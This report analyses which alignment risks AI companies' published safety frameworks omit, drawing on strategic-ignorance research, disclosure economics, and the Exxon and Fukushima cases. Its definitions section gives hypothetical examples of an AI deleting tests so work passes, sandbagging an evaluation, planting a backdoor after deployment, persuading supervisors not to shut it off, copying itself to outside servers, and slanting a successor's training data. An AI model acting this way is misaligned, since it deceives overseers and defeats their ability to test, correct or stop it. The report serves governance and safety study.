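# Which alignment risks company safety frameworks leave out, and why

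## What safety frameworks are and what counts as leaving a risk out

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its most capable AI models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. All of them concern large-scale harm, but there is no agreed threshold for how large. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which proposes grading these documents from A to F, sets the threshold for catastrophe at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, a figure it calls somewhat arbitrary. California's 2025 law SB 53 uses a much lower threshold, under which a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or badly injure over 50 people or cause property losses above $1 billion (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*,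 2025).

### How a framework works

The company starts with a list of risks. For each risk, it writes a threat model, which is a plausible path from something a model can do to severe harm. At a point on that path it sets a capability threshold, a described level of ability that triggers extra safeguards or review once a model reaches it. The company then tests its models, applies safeguards to those that cross the threshold, and decides whether to go ahead.

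Biological weapons are the most developed case. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the organisation that first proposed such policies, quotes version 2 of OpenAI's framework. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives people with only basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 gave them. OpenAI's tests for this ability are designed to draw out the most a model can do, because a weak test would make a dangerous model look harmless. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A further threshold, Critical, applies to a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must have safeguards in place during that model's development, whether or not it plans a release.

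Companies have acted on such rules. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*).

To decide whether to proceed, a company needs an acceptance criterion, which states when it will treat the remaining risk as tolerable. "Sufficiently minimize" is one such criterion, but it leaves nearly everything to judgment. Elon Musk's company xAI instead requires its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. That is easy to check, but it measures only how the model handles a set of questions, not how likely an attack is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a more direct method, in which the company states how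 much risk would be too much. For instance, the company might say that the chance of criminals using the system to do a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. Companies seldom do this. Bengio and colleagues found that risk thresholds are often implicit, so readers have to infer them from what a company does when a model gets close to one.

The EU Code of Practice, a 2025 code that providers of the most capable models can use to show they comply with the EU AI Act, lets each company choose its own tolerance for risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that the company must set that tolerance in advance, so that it cannot loosen the standard just before a release.

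### From voluntary policies to legal duties

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a trial version that December, Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, and the coding company Magic published one in July. Also in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the text kept by AGORA, commits each company to publish a framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable". Each company also promises not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

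Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories had a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published none, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, and two, IBM and Samsung, that had published other kinds of documents.

Governments meanwhile began requiring companies to write frameworks. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, with enforcement a year later, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and a large developer there must now write a framework, publish it and comply with it. New York's governor signed the amended version of a similar law on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor of Illinois signed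 a third on July 6, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). Neither law is in force yet. New York's takes effect in January 2027, and the Illinois duties to publish a framework and undergo yearly outside audits begin in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

These laws grew out of what companies were already doing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, finds that the heavier American bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice passed. SB 53 prescribes the topics a framework must address and leaves the content to the company. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as relying on companies' expertise while public bodies check their claims. So a company with a legally required framework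 can still set most of its thresholds itself. That may change in California, which on November 18, 2026 released recommendations, not yet law, that the state set baseline standards itself and have the power to order a shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

Frameworks also change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* shows nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, five of them from 2026. Any claim that a company leaves out a risk therefore applies only to one dated version of its framework.

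### Misuse and alignment risk

Most entries in these documents concern misuse, in which a person intends harm and the model helps. For example, a small group might use a chatbot to work out how to grow a pathogen. Alignment risk is the risk of harm from what an AI system itself pursues or does against its developers' intent. A small example is an agent that is told to make a program pass its tests and deletes the tests.

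It is not always clear whether a framework leaves a risk out. Google DeepMind's framework includes harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to change people's beliefs or behaviour on a scale that causes severe harm, and classes it as misuse. A model that persuaded its supervisors not to switch it off would also be manipulating people, but without anyone misusing it.

Deceptive alignment is when a model behaves well in training or testing but has aims it would act on elsewhere. For example, a coding model might write clean code in every evaluation, then plant a backdoor once it concludes that its code will be deployed. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. Deceptive alignment could lead to this, but loss of control can also happen without deception. An agent that copies itself to outside servers because its task seems to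 require it may not have deceived anyone, but its operators still cannot turn it off.

A model sandbags when it deliberately underperforms on a test. For example, a model that can break into well-defended networks might fail a hacking evaluation on purpose and so score below the threshold. That would directly undermine the framework, since every later step depends on the test result. OpenAI, in the version METR quotes, defines sandbagging as both an "ability and propensity". Propensity poses a difficulty for the whole design, because capability thresholds do not measure it. For misuse, ability is a fair proxy for danger, because somebody will probably want the weapon. Alignment risk also depends on what the model is inclined to do, and a capable model may have no harmful inclination, or may hide it.

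Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not it is ever released. A company might let an unreleased model write and run code on its own research systems for months. If its framework requires tests "before deployment", and deployment means release to customers, the company could do this without testing the model and still follow the framework. SB 53 also defines "deploy" narrowly, as making a model available to a third party, so the legislature had to add internal use as a separate topic.

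### Five levels of coverage

Whether a document mentions a risk is a poor measure of whether the company manages it, so a five-level scale is more useful. The table illustrates the levels with an invented risk, successor tampering, in which a model that helps prepare training data for the next model slants the data so that its successor will share its aims. The wording in the right-hand column is also invented.

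| Coverage level | What the document contains | How it might read |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing on the risk | (no sentence) |
| Excluded with reasons | The risk, and why the company does not manage it here | "We do not track successor tampering, because engineers review all training data." |
| Named | The risk as a concern, perhaps with a promise of research | "Models may one day tamper with their successors. We are studying this." |
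| Given a threshold | A level of ability that triggers safeguards or review | "Level 1: the model can alter training data without reviewers noticing in one trial out of ten. Reaching it triggers a review." |
| Binding | A threshold with safeguards, an acceptance criterion and a duty to stop | "At Level 1, a model may work on training data only if monitors catch 99 of 100 planted changes. Otherwise we halt that work and the successor's training." |

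People can read a framework correctly and still disagree about whether it covers a risk. Suppose a company's framework addresses successor tampering only in the "named" sentence, in its introduction, and the "threshold" sentences, in an appendix. A journalist who searches the text finds successor tampering twice and reports that the company covers it. A researcher who counts thresholds agrees. An engineer looks for what the company must do if the review finds real tampering, finds no requirement, and concludes that the framework omits the risk.

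Real comparisons have the same problem. METR's table of the risks each company covers lists misalignment for Google DeepMind. That listing is based on two levels in version 3.0 of the company's framework for a model's ability to undermine human control, both of which Google DeepMind marks as illustrative. The table lists three risks for OpenAI, and none is deceptive alignment. OpenAI's framework does name "Undermining Safeguards", meaning a model deceiving or sabotaging those who oversee it, but places it among its "Research Categories", areas that need more work or do not meet its criteria for full tracking. In effect, METR counts a risk as covered only if the framework gives it a threshold, which is a reasonable standard. Counting every named risk would add OpenAI to the companies that cover this one, while a standard one step stricter than METR's would probably remove Google DeepMind.

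The levels measure commitment, and a higher level does not always mean more candor. A reasoned exclusion can be more informative than a bare mention because outsiders can check the reason, such as a claim that engineers review all the training data. "Binding" means that the company has written down a condition under which it must stop, not that a court would enforce the promise. The company can still rewrite the condition, though SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

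### Three meanings of leaving out

When critics say that a company leaves out a risk, they may mean that the company doesn't know enough about it, either because nobody has thought of the threat or because the company has no way to measure it. Anthropic gave the second kind of reason in version 2.2 of its policy, which listed cyberattacks for investigation because the right threshold was "not clear at present". Such ignorance is common in a young field and often innocent, but it can also benefit the company. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below their thresholds. When a company deliberately avoids knowledge, or a record of it, because having it would cause it problems, this is called strategic ignorance.

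A company may also know about a risk but leave it out of its public documents, or not write it down at all. The Future of Life Institute (2025) noted in a review of company practice that, under an earlier policy, Anthropic kept a current list of the specific chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities that worried it, and shared the list only with selected bodies such as the government's AI Safety Institute. Publishing a precise list of dangerous capabilities would help people who want to misuse them. SB 53 also permits a company to redact what it must to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, provided it describes and justifies the redaction as far as those concerns allow. Under the same law, summaries of the risks of internal use go to a state office and are exempt from public-records requests. An outsider therefore cannot easily tell whether a company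 that omits a risk from a public document has assessed it privately in detail or not at all.

A framework can also describe a risk without committing the company to act on it. xAI's framework, in the version METR quotes, lists measures that the company "may utilize", and Google DeepMind calls its approach to misalignment "exploratory". Both companies clearly know of the risks and have disclosed them. Their tentative language could reflect caution about an immature science or reluctance to accept a rule that might later delay a product.

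The three kinds of omission require different evidence. Anyone can confirm that a commitment is missing by reading the published framework closely. Proving that a company knew of a risk and left it out requires evidence from outside the framework, such as another of the company's publications, a regulator's file or an employee's account. Proving that the company didn't know of the risk is even harder, because a company that never ran a test can publish the same framework as one that ran it and didn't disclose the result.

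## Why organisations avoid learning about a risk or recording it

An organisation can be better off not knowing about a hazard, because if it never studies one, it has no report for a court to demand and no result that might delay a product. Sociologists and historians have documented this avoidance of knowledge in drug regulation, tobacco and climate policy. Experimenters have reproduced it with a few dollars at stake. Economists have worked out when a company can keep quiet about its product without customers assuming the worst.

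### Ignorance as an asset

The sociologist Linsey McGoey introduced the term "strategic ignorance" to her field in 2007. She told the magazine New Humanist that it means "the ability to exploit the unknowns in any environment" to gain or keep power. Psychologists and behavioural economists use the term more narrowly, to describe a person avoiding inconvenient facts. McGoey also uses it for what powerful people do to stop facts from emerging. One of her examples is Tony Blair, who as British prime minister pressed his attorney general to halt an investigation into bribery at the arms maker BAE Systems. The investigation stopped before it produced findings.

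McGoey (2012), in *The logic of strategic ignorance*, studied how the US Food and Drug Administration came to license Ketek, a Sanofi-Aventis antibiotic linked to liver failure. McGoey found that doctors, regulators and the manufacturer often competed to show that they had known least about the drug, since the party that knew least has the best defence against liability after a disaster.

The idea has a logical difficulty, which Bovensiepen and Pelkmans (2020) raise about the related notion of wilful blindness. People who choose not to know something must already have some idea of what they are avoiding, so their blindness is not quite real. But people can suspect something without knowing it. A manager who has heard that a test might go badly knows enough to avoid ordering it. American courts rely on the same distinction. Under what lawyers informally call the "ostrich instruction", defendants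 who deliberately avoided learning about their own illegal acts cannot plead ignorance. McGoey cites the executives of the energy company Enron. Their direct part in the fraud was unclear, but courts convicted them because they could and should have known about it.

To prove strategic ignorance, an investigator has to show that people had grounds for suspicion, could reasonably have found out more, and chose not to because of what they might learn. Motive is the hardest of these to prove. *How to study strategic ignorance in organizations* (Van Portfliet and Fanchini, 2023) points out that people who are suppressing knowledge will rarely discuss it in an interview, and suggests looking instead for objects or topics that different groups in the organisation interpret differently. One whistleblower it describes, whose employer systematically evaded tax, talked at length about high staff turnover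 and disappearing files but did not speak openly about the fraud.

McGoey concedes that nobody detects the most successful cases, so nobody knows how common the practice is. This also makes the theory easy to abuse, because a critic can treat every missing document as a sign of avoidance and never be proved wrong.

### Neglect, doubt and discomfort

Ignorance can serve somebody's interests even if nobody planned it. In the opening chapter of *Agnotology*, a collection on how ignorance comes about, Robert Proctor distinguishes ignorance produced by deliberate deception from ignorance of what nobody has found out yet and ignorance that results from researchers looking in one place and not another (Proctor and Schiebinger, 2008). Londa Schiebinger's example of this selective attention is the trade in plants between Europe and its colonies. Europeans brought home quinine, which treats malaria,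 but not knowledge of the plants that women in the colonies used to end pregnancies. European governments wanted larger populations, and perhaps nobody ever decided to suppress the information. Proctor adds that knowledge lost in this way often stays lost without further effort.

Selective neglect is the easiest of these claims to prove because it requires no evidence of intent. One only has to show that a comparable subject received attention, that this one did not, and that the difference suited the people choosing what to study.

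Proctor's main case of deliberate deception is the American tobacco industry, which faced extensive evidence in the early 1950s that cigarettes were killing tens of thousands of people a year. Cigarette makers responded with a multimillion-dollar campaign to persuade smokers that the danger was unproven. They dismissed epidemiology as "mere statistics". When researchers painted tobacco tar on the backs of mice and the mice developed cancer, the companies conceded only that smoke contained "mouse carcinogens". They called for laboratory proof while knowing that smokers' diseases were hard to reproduce in animals. Smokers develop cancer over twenty or thirty years, and rats do not live that long.

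In court, tobacco companies argued that everybody had always known smoking was dangerous, so smokers had only themselves to blame. They also argued that scientists had not settled the question, so the companies had no duty to warn anyone. The best evidence of what they were doing came from their own files, including a 1969 memo in which someone at Brown & Williamson wrote, "Doubt is our product."

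The epidemiologist David Michaels uses the term "manufactured uncertainty" for deliberately making a known risk look more doubtful than the evidence warrants. His chapter in *Agnotology* extends the argument from tobacco to other hazardous products. The historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway made a similar case in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). According to Kourany and Carrier's summary in *Science and the Production of Ignorance* (2020), Oreskes and Conway argued that a small group of politically conservative scientists worked behind the scenes to delay public recognition of acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming.

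Proving that a company manufactured uncertainty requires dated records of both what the company or its experts knew and what they told the public at the time. A call for more research is not enough evidence, because it may be sincere and, in a young science, is often correct.

Rayner (2012), in *Uncomfortable knowledge*, argues that institutions need a simplified picture of the world in order to act, and that they push out knowledge that contradicts it. Rayner lists four ways of doing this: denial, dismissal, diversion and displacement. If an engineer warns that a dam is leaking, the dam's owner could deny the leak, dismiss the engineer's measurements as faulty, or divert attention by announcing a study of something else. Displacement means managing a substitute for the problem, such as refining a computer model of the dam instead of repairing the dam.

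Rayner calls these strategies implicit, so people can follow them without a plan and in good conscience. To show that an organisation used one, an investigator must find that the knowledge existed somewhere inside it and that the official account left it out, but does not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive. Motives inside organisations are usually mixed anyway. Alvesson, Einola and Schaefer (2022) argue this about employees who avoid informing themselves, in *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations*.

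These accounts differ on who knows about the risk. With strategic ignorance and selective neglect, possibly no one does. With uncomfortable knowledge, some insiders know, but the institution does not act on what they know. With manufactured uncertainty, the company's leaders know and mislead everyone else.

### Experiments on choosing not to know

Motive is easier to study in a laboratory, where experimenters can offer people free information and see who turns it down. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) paired participants anonymously. One person in each pair chose between option A, which paid the chooser $6 and the partner $1, and option B, which paid each of them $5. Seventy-four percent chose B, giving up a dollar so that the partner would get four more.

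For another group, the experimenters kept the chooser's payments at $6 for A and $5 for B, but there was now an even chance that the partner's payments were swapped, with $5 under A and $1 under B. In that case, A was better for both people. Choosers could click a button to find out which case applied, at no cost.

*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) describes an experiment in which people could click to learn whether option A would hurt their partner. Forty-four percent did not click, and 86% of those took A, accepting an even chance that their partner would get only $1. Among the people who clicked and learned that A would hurt their partner, only 25% took it.

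Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people share mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Drawing on work with Weiss, Spiekermann suggests a more charitable reading, that some people may sincerely believe fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know it will help. On this view they are not making an excuse, although they could have found out for free whether it would help and did not.

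Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the experiment's basic result with a double-blind design that also controlled for other explanations. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants, covering 56 treatment effects, and found that 40% of participants avoided information they could easily have had. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when they received it automatically. *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, a Scientific American article by two of the same researchers, reports that 55% of people made the generous choice when everyone knew the consequences, compared with 39% when people could avoid knowing.

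Some of those who stayed ignorant may just have been lazy or confused. To check, the researchers compared people who had asked for the information with people who had received it without asking. Those who asked were seven percentage points more likely to be generous, whereas the two groups should have behaved alike if people had skipped the button at random. Selfish people's lack of interest in the information could also produce this gap, but it cannot explain the fall from 55% to 39%, because they take the larger payment in either setting. Some participants who would have shared if told the facts must therefore have ended up not knowing them. The researchers attribute this at least partly to people's wish to avoid judging themselves, though they cannot rule out that some missed the button by accident.

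The share of people who avoid the information depends heavily on the setting. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) collects rates from 14 of the published studies, which range from 16% to 73% with a median of 44%. Ignorance fell sharply when participants had to actively choose whether to know, and fell further when the default was to see the information. Some studies, including ones with Norwegian participants, found no effect. Grossman and Hua think that inattention and limited memory may explain a sizable portion of the behaviour.

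These experiments tested individuals who had a dollar to lose, whereas in a company the researcher who suspects a problem and the executive who would bear the consequences of confirming it are often different people. Groups may well do worse than individuals, as Spiekermann suggests, because a biased belief is easier to keep when all of a person's peers share it. The experiments establish that ordinary people avoid facts that could cost them money, even without conspiring to do so. They also suggest that procedure matters, so a company that sends every test result to its decision-makers by default should expect less avoidance than one that waits for them to ask.

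People also hide what they know. In an experiment by Ockenfels and Werner that Spiekermann describes, 701 members of the German public said how they would divide either €1,000 or €3,000 with a stranger. When the stranger would not find out the size of the sum, 7.6% chose to give exactly €500 out of €3,000, which looks like an even split of €1,000, compared with 2.6% when the stranger would find out.

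### When silence gives a company away

A company should find this kind of hiding difficult if its customers wonder why it is silent. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and an article by the economist Paul Milgrom from the same year set out the argument. Suppose a product's safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each company knows its own number and can prove it for free, but cannot lie. Customers pay in proportion to the safety they expect.

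If every company stays silent, customers assume the average, 0.5. A company with a safety of 0.8 loses money by staying silent, so it publishes its number, and so does every other company above 0.5. Customers now know that a silent company is below 0.5, and they assume 0.25. This gives every company above 0.25 a reason to publish, which lowers the assumption again. This continues until only a company with a safety of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling, and if it worked in practice there would be little need for disclosure laws.

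The accounting theorist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling stops if customers are unsure whether the company has any information. A silent company might be hiding a bad result, or it might never have run the test, and it has no way to prove that it did not. Let *p* be the probability that a company is informed. An informed company publishes if its safety is above some cutoff *x* and otherwise stays silent. Customers who meet with silence are therefore looking at a mixture of uninformed companies, whose average safety is ½, and informed companies below the cutoff, whose average is *x*/2. The expected safety of a silent company is

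[(1−*p*)·½ + *p*·*x*·(*x*/2)] / [(1−*p*) + *p*·*x*]

The denominator is the share of all companies that are silent. The numerator multiplies each group's share by its average safety. A company exactly at the cutoff must do equally well by publishing or by staying silent, so this expression has to equal *x*. Rearranging gives

*p*·*x*²/2 + (1−*p*)·*x* − (1−*p*)/2 = 0

The solution is *x* = 0.41 when *p* = 0.5 and *x* = 0.24 when *p* = 0.9. A reader can use the same equation to work out how much to infer from silence.

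| Probability that a company is informed (*p*) | Informed companies stay silent below (*x*) | Share of all companies that are silent | Share of silent companies that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When few companies test, most silent ones have no results to report, and customers mark their products down only slightly. Once almost all companies test, most silent ones are withholding results, so customers mark down the products of all silent companies much further, including honest ones that have not tested. The untested products have an expected safety of 0.5, but at *p* = 0.9 customers value them at 0.24.

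Outsiders can therefore put pressure on a company without forcing it to disclose anything. A cheap standard test would raise *p*, because a company could no longer plausibly claim it had not looked. Results from competitors with similar products would also raise *p*.

The model simplifies by assuming that companies never lie, that customers reason well about silence, and that the people at risk are the buyers. If a product mostly endangers people who never bought it, customers have less reason to punish silence, so the market puts less pressure on companies to disclose risks.

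### Why compulsory disclosure can weaken the motive to test

Lawmakers could require companies to publish whatever they find. This would help customers when companies already have the results, but a company that knows it will have to publish a test's results may decide not to run the test.

In the example at *p* = 0.5, an untested product sells as if its safety were 0.41. If the company tests the product and may keep the result private, it will publish a good result and withhold a bad one, and it can expect an average price of 0.59. The test is therefore worth 0.17 to the company, before the cost of testing. If disclosure is compulsory, customers take silence as proof that the company did not test, so an untested product sells at 0.5. A tested product also sells at 0.5 on average, because good and bad results cancel out. The company then gains nothing from testing and will not pay for it.

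Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analysed a fuller version, in which a company can adjust its price to the test result and its sales depend on what customers believe. In their model, companies still gain something from testing when disclosure is mandatory, but less than when they may stay silent, so they test less. Either rule can be better for society, because voluntary disclosure lets companies hide bad results but also leads them to test more and so disclose more good ones.

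Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that people spend too much on acquiring information when disclosure is voluntary, and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. A later paper, *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, finds that compulsory disclosure no longer gives the best possible outcome when owners know more than buyers even before they investigate. A company that builds a complicated product is usually in that position.

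Only some forms of liability change the result. Under a negligence rule, where a company pays only if it was careless, Polinsky and Shavell reach essentially the same conclusions. Under strict liability, where it pays for all harm regardless of care, customers know they will receive compensation and don't need the information, so the two disclosure rules work equally well. This assumes the company can pay, which it might not be able to do for harms on the scale that AI safety frameworks address.

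The obvious remedy is to require companies to test for risks as well as publish the results. Polinsky and Shavell note that American regulators require some tests, but only limited ones. Bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and they don't have to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame of set intensity for 30 minutes, but they don't have to test for longer or check whether the smoke is toxic. A company can therefore pass every required test and still avoid investigating a risk it fears it would find. A duty to disclose also works only if the state can sometimes discover that a company has the information.

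### Exxon's climate projections

In the 1970s and 1980s the oil company Exxon ran a serious research programme on climate change. Reporters published internal memos from it in 2015. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the temperature projections that company scientists had recorded between 1977 and 2003, in internal documents and academic papers, with the warming that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average the scientists had projected warming of 0.20°C per decade, which matches independent academic and government projections of the period.

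The company's public message was different. In an earlier study, from 2017, Supran and Oreskes classified its documents by their position on whether climate change was real and caused by people. About 80% of the internal documents that took a position acknowledged that it was. Among the company's paid opinion pieces in *The New York Times*, 12% acknowledged it and 81% expressed doubt. One of those pieces, from 2000, was headlined "Unsettled Science".

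ExxonMobil has rejected the charge that it misled the public. It objected that many of the earlier newspaper pieces came from Mobil, a separate company until the two merged in 1999, while the research was Exxon's. Supran and Oreskes answered in 2020 with an analysis that treated the companies separately and found that Exxon, Mobil and the merged company had each made misleading statements. ExxonMobil also pointed out that its scientists had published much of their work in journals. That is true, so this was not secrecy in the ordinary sense. Anyone who followed the journals could have read parts of the research while the company told newspaper readers that the science was too uncertain to act on.

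ExxonMobil's internal records contained dates and numbers, which let researchers show that the company's own scientists had projected warming accurately before and during the years when it publicly cast doubt on climate science. This settled what the company knew, but not its motive or legal guilt. In 2019 a New York judge ruled for ExxonMobil in a fraud case about what it had told investors on the costs of climate regulation. The company's conduct still meets the test for manufactured uncertainty better than almost any other example, because both its internal projections and its public statements survive.

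### TEPCO's tsunami estimate

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, whose main buildings stood 10 metres above the sea. In 2002 a Japanese government body warned that a large earthquake could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, and cause a tsunami. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used that warning to calculate that a tsunami at the plant could reach 15.7 metres. The plant's protection at the time was based on a maximum of 5.7 metres.

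In July 2008 Sakae Muto, a senior TEPCO executive, decided not to start work on tsunami defences and instead to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the calculation method. In September, managers at a plant meeting received a document that described tsunami measures as unavoidable, and the organisers collected the copies afterwards. The document became public years later, when TEPCO submitted it in a shareholder lawsuit. TEPCO told the nuclear regulator about the 15.7-metre estimate on March 7, 2011. Four days later a tsunami of about that height flooded the plant and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down.

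TEPCO at first described the estimate as a trial calculation based on assumptions that experts had not accepted, and the request for further study can be read as ordinary caution. In 2012, however, the Japanese parliament's independent commission called the accident man-made and found that the company and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami above ground level could cause a total loss of power. That October, TEPCO's own reform task force conceded that the company had feared that improved defences might worry people living near the plant and strengthen lawsuits against it. The task force also acknowledged a latent fear that the plant would have to shut down until the work was complete.

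An admission of motive like this is rare. The calculation and the delay in reporting it show what TEPCO knew and did not tell the regulator, but they could not establish its motive. Rayner's idea of displacement fits the events well, since the company worked on the method of estimating a tsunami while leaving the sea wall unchanged. Collecting the copies after the meeting looks more like avoiding a record.

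Even so, courts that read largely the same internal evidence disagreed about how much a company must do in response to an uncertain estimate. Japanese criminal courts acquitted the executives, holding that they could not have foreseen such a tsunami with enough certainty to require a shutdown. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen for failing to act, but a higher court overturned that order in 2025.

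Both cases are known because somebody at each company had done the calculation. If a company had decided in 2008 not to calculate the height of a tsunami, a commission would have found almost no evidence of the risk being avoided. Documented cases therefore overrepresent companies that concealed what they knew and underrepresent those that avoided finding out, by an amount that nobody can measure.

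### What to expect in AI companies' frameworks

If AI companies avoid or withhold damaging knowledge, their frameworks should be weakest on the risks that would be most damaging to admit. Naming biological weapons does a company fairly little harm, because the threat comes from outsiders and the company can offer a safeguard. Admitting that a model may deceive its testers is more damaging, because it casts doubt on the tests that the company relies on to release every other product. Alignment risks also have few standard tests, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has looked for them, and in Dye's model that is when a company can stay silent with little penalty. A sincere inability to measure a risk would leave the same gap, so the most informative cases are those in which a company had already measured a risk or published research on it and still left it out of its framework.

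A company that cannot leave a risk out can describe it vaguely. An experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez, which Spiekermann also reports, shows how people come to believe in a standard that suits them. One player could split $10 evenly, keep $8, or toss a coin to choose between the two. Among the players who made the offer, 81% thought the coin toss was fair, compared with 51% of those who received it. Companies that write their own acceptance criteria are in the position of the player making the offer. Their documents should then use words such as "may" and "exploratory" for risks that are burdensome to address, and exact wording for those that are easy to address. If the wording is equally vague throughout, legal caution or an immature science is a more likely cause.

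If the theory is right, a company with something to lose will also do little to search for new risks. Its framework would describe in detail how it tests for the risks on its list but include little on how it looks for others. A company that pays for open-ended searches, lets outsiders take part and publishes results that embarrass it would be evidence against the theory.

Timing is perhaps the best test of this theory. If the theory is right, a costly risk should enter a framework soon after the information becomes obtainable through a law, a regulator or an outside tester, and not simply when the science improves. Strategic ignorance would not easily explain a company that adopted a binding rule on such a risk years before anyone could demand one. A company under pressure may also add a risk to its framework without testing for it any more than before. Polinsky and Shavell's result implies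 that a duty to publish, without a duty to test, can leave a company with less reason to investigate.

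## How company frameworks compare with laws, official reports and academic lists

The most detailed study of what companies have promised is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them, and organises the people who make decisions about them.

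A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial one and 100% for exemplary treatment. Firm promises score higher than statements that the company "may consider" something. For example, Meta earned 75% for stating how much risk is too much, because it listed the specific catastrophes it must prevent. Google DeepMind earned 10% on the same criterion because it referred to "severe harm" without defining it.

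Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and the Emirati company G42 with 24%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, which is three times the median but still 46 points short of the full standard.

### Listed risks and unlisted ones

Nine of the twelve companies monitor two to four kinds of risk, chosen from biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. SaferAI counts AI that automates AI research under loss of control.

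Few companies explain why they left risks off their lists. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for giving reasons. OpenAI and Meta publish the conditions a risk must meet to be listed, but don't explain which condition each missing risk fails. Cohere says it rejects risks from autonomous models because research on them is too immature, but it still scored no more than 10%. A company may therefore have scored low either because it gave no reason or because the researchers found its reason weak.

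Companies scored even lower on finding new risks. Nine got zero for committing to look for kinds of danger that no one has listed yet, and the other three got at most 10%. Companies could be deliberately avoiding knowledge of these risks, but the gap could also come from a habit of copying competitors' lists.

According to the study, OpenAI's 2023 trial framework promised a "dedicated workstream" for new categories of risk, but the version that SaferAI scored does not, so at least one company had thought of such a commitment and dropped it. Anthropic described open-ended searches for harmful behaviour in a 2022 research paper. SaferAI gave no credit for this because the practice was not in Anthropic's framework, but it shows that a company can carry out such searches without promising to do so.

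SaferAI scored three kinds of safeguard separately. The best score was 74% for security, meaning measures that stop people from stealing a model or the model from copying itself out of the company's systems, and 40% for measures against misuse. For measures against loss of control, the best score was 30% and the median was 6%. These scores were low because such measures should supply positive evidence that a model is safe even if it has dangerous abilities, and companies mostly describe research they are still doing.

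Stelling and colleagues accept that this may reflect reasonable uncertainty, since nobody yet has proven methods. That explanation does not apply to governance, where companies could copy risk committees and internal audits from banks. The median governance score was 20%, although a company that combined its competitors' best practices would score 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Auditors record what managers failed to do, so a wish to avoid such records would explain these zeros at least as well as inexperience would.

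### How much the scores can show

The researchers measured companies against a standard that one of them, Siméon Campos, had helped to propose, and which they call aspirational. They read only the frameworks, so a company with a thin document scores badly even if its private practice is careful, and a company can score well while breaking its promises. xAI, for instance, released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Companies also earn points for describing a process, whether or not it would work.

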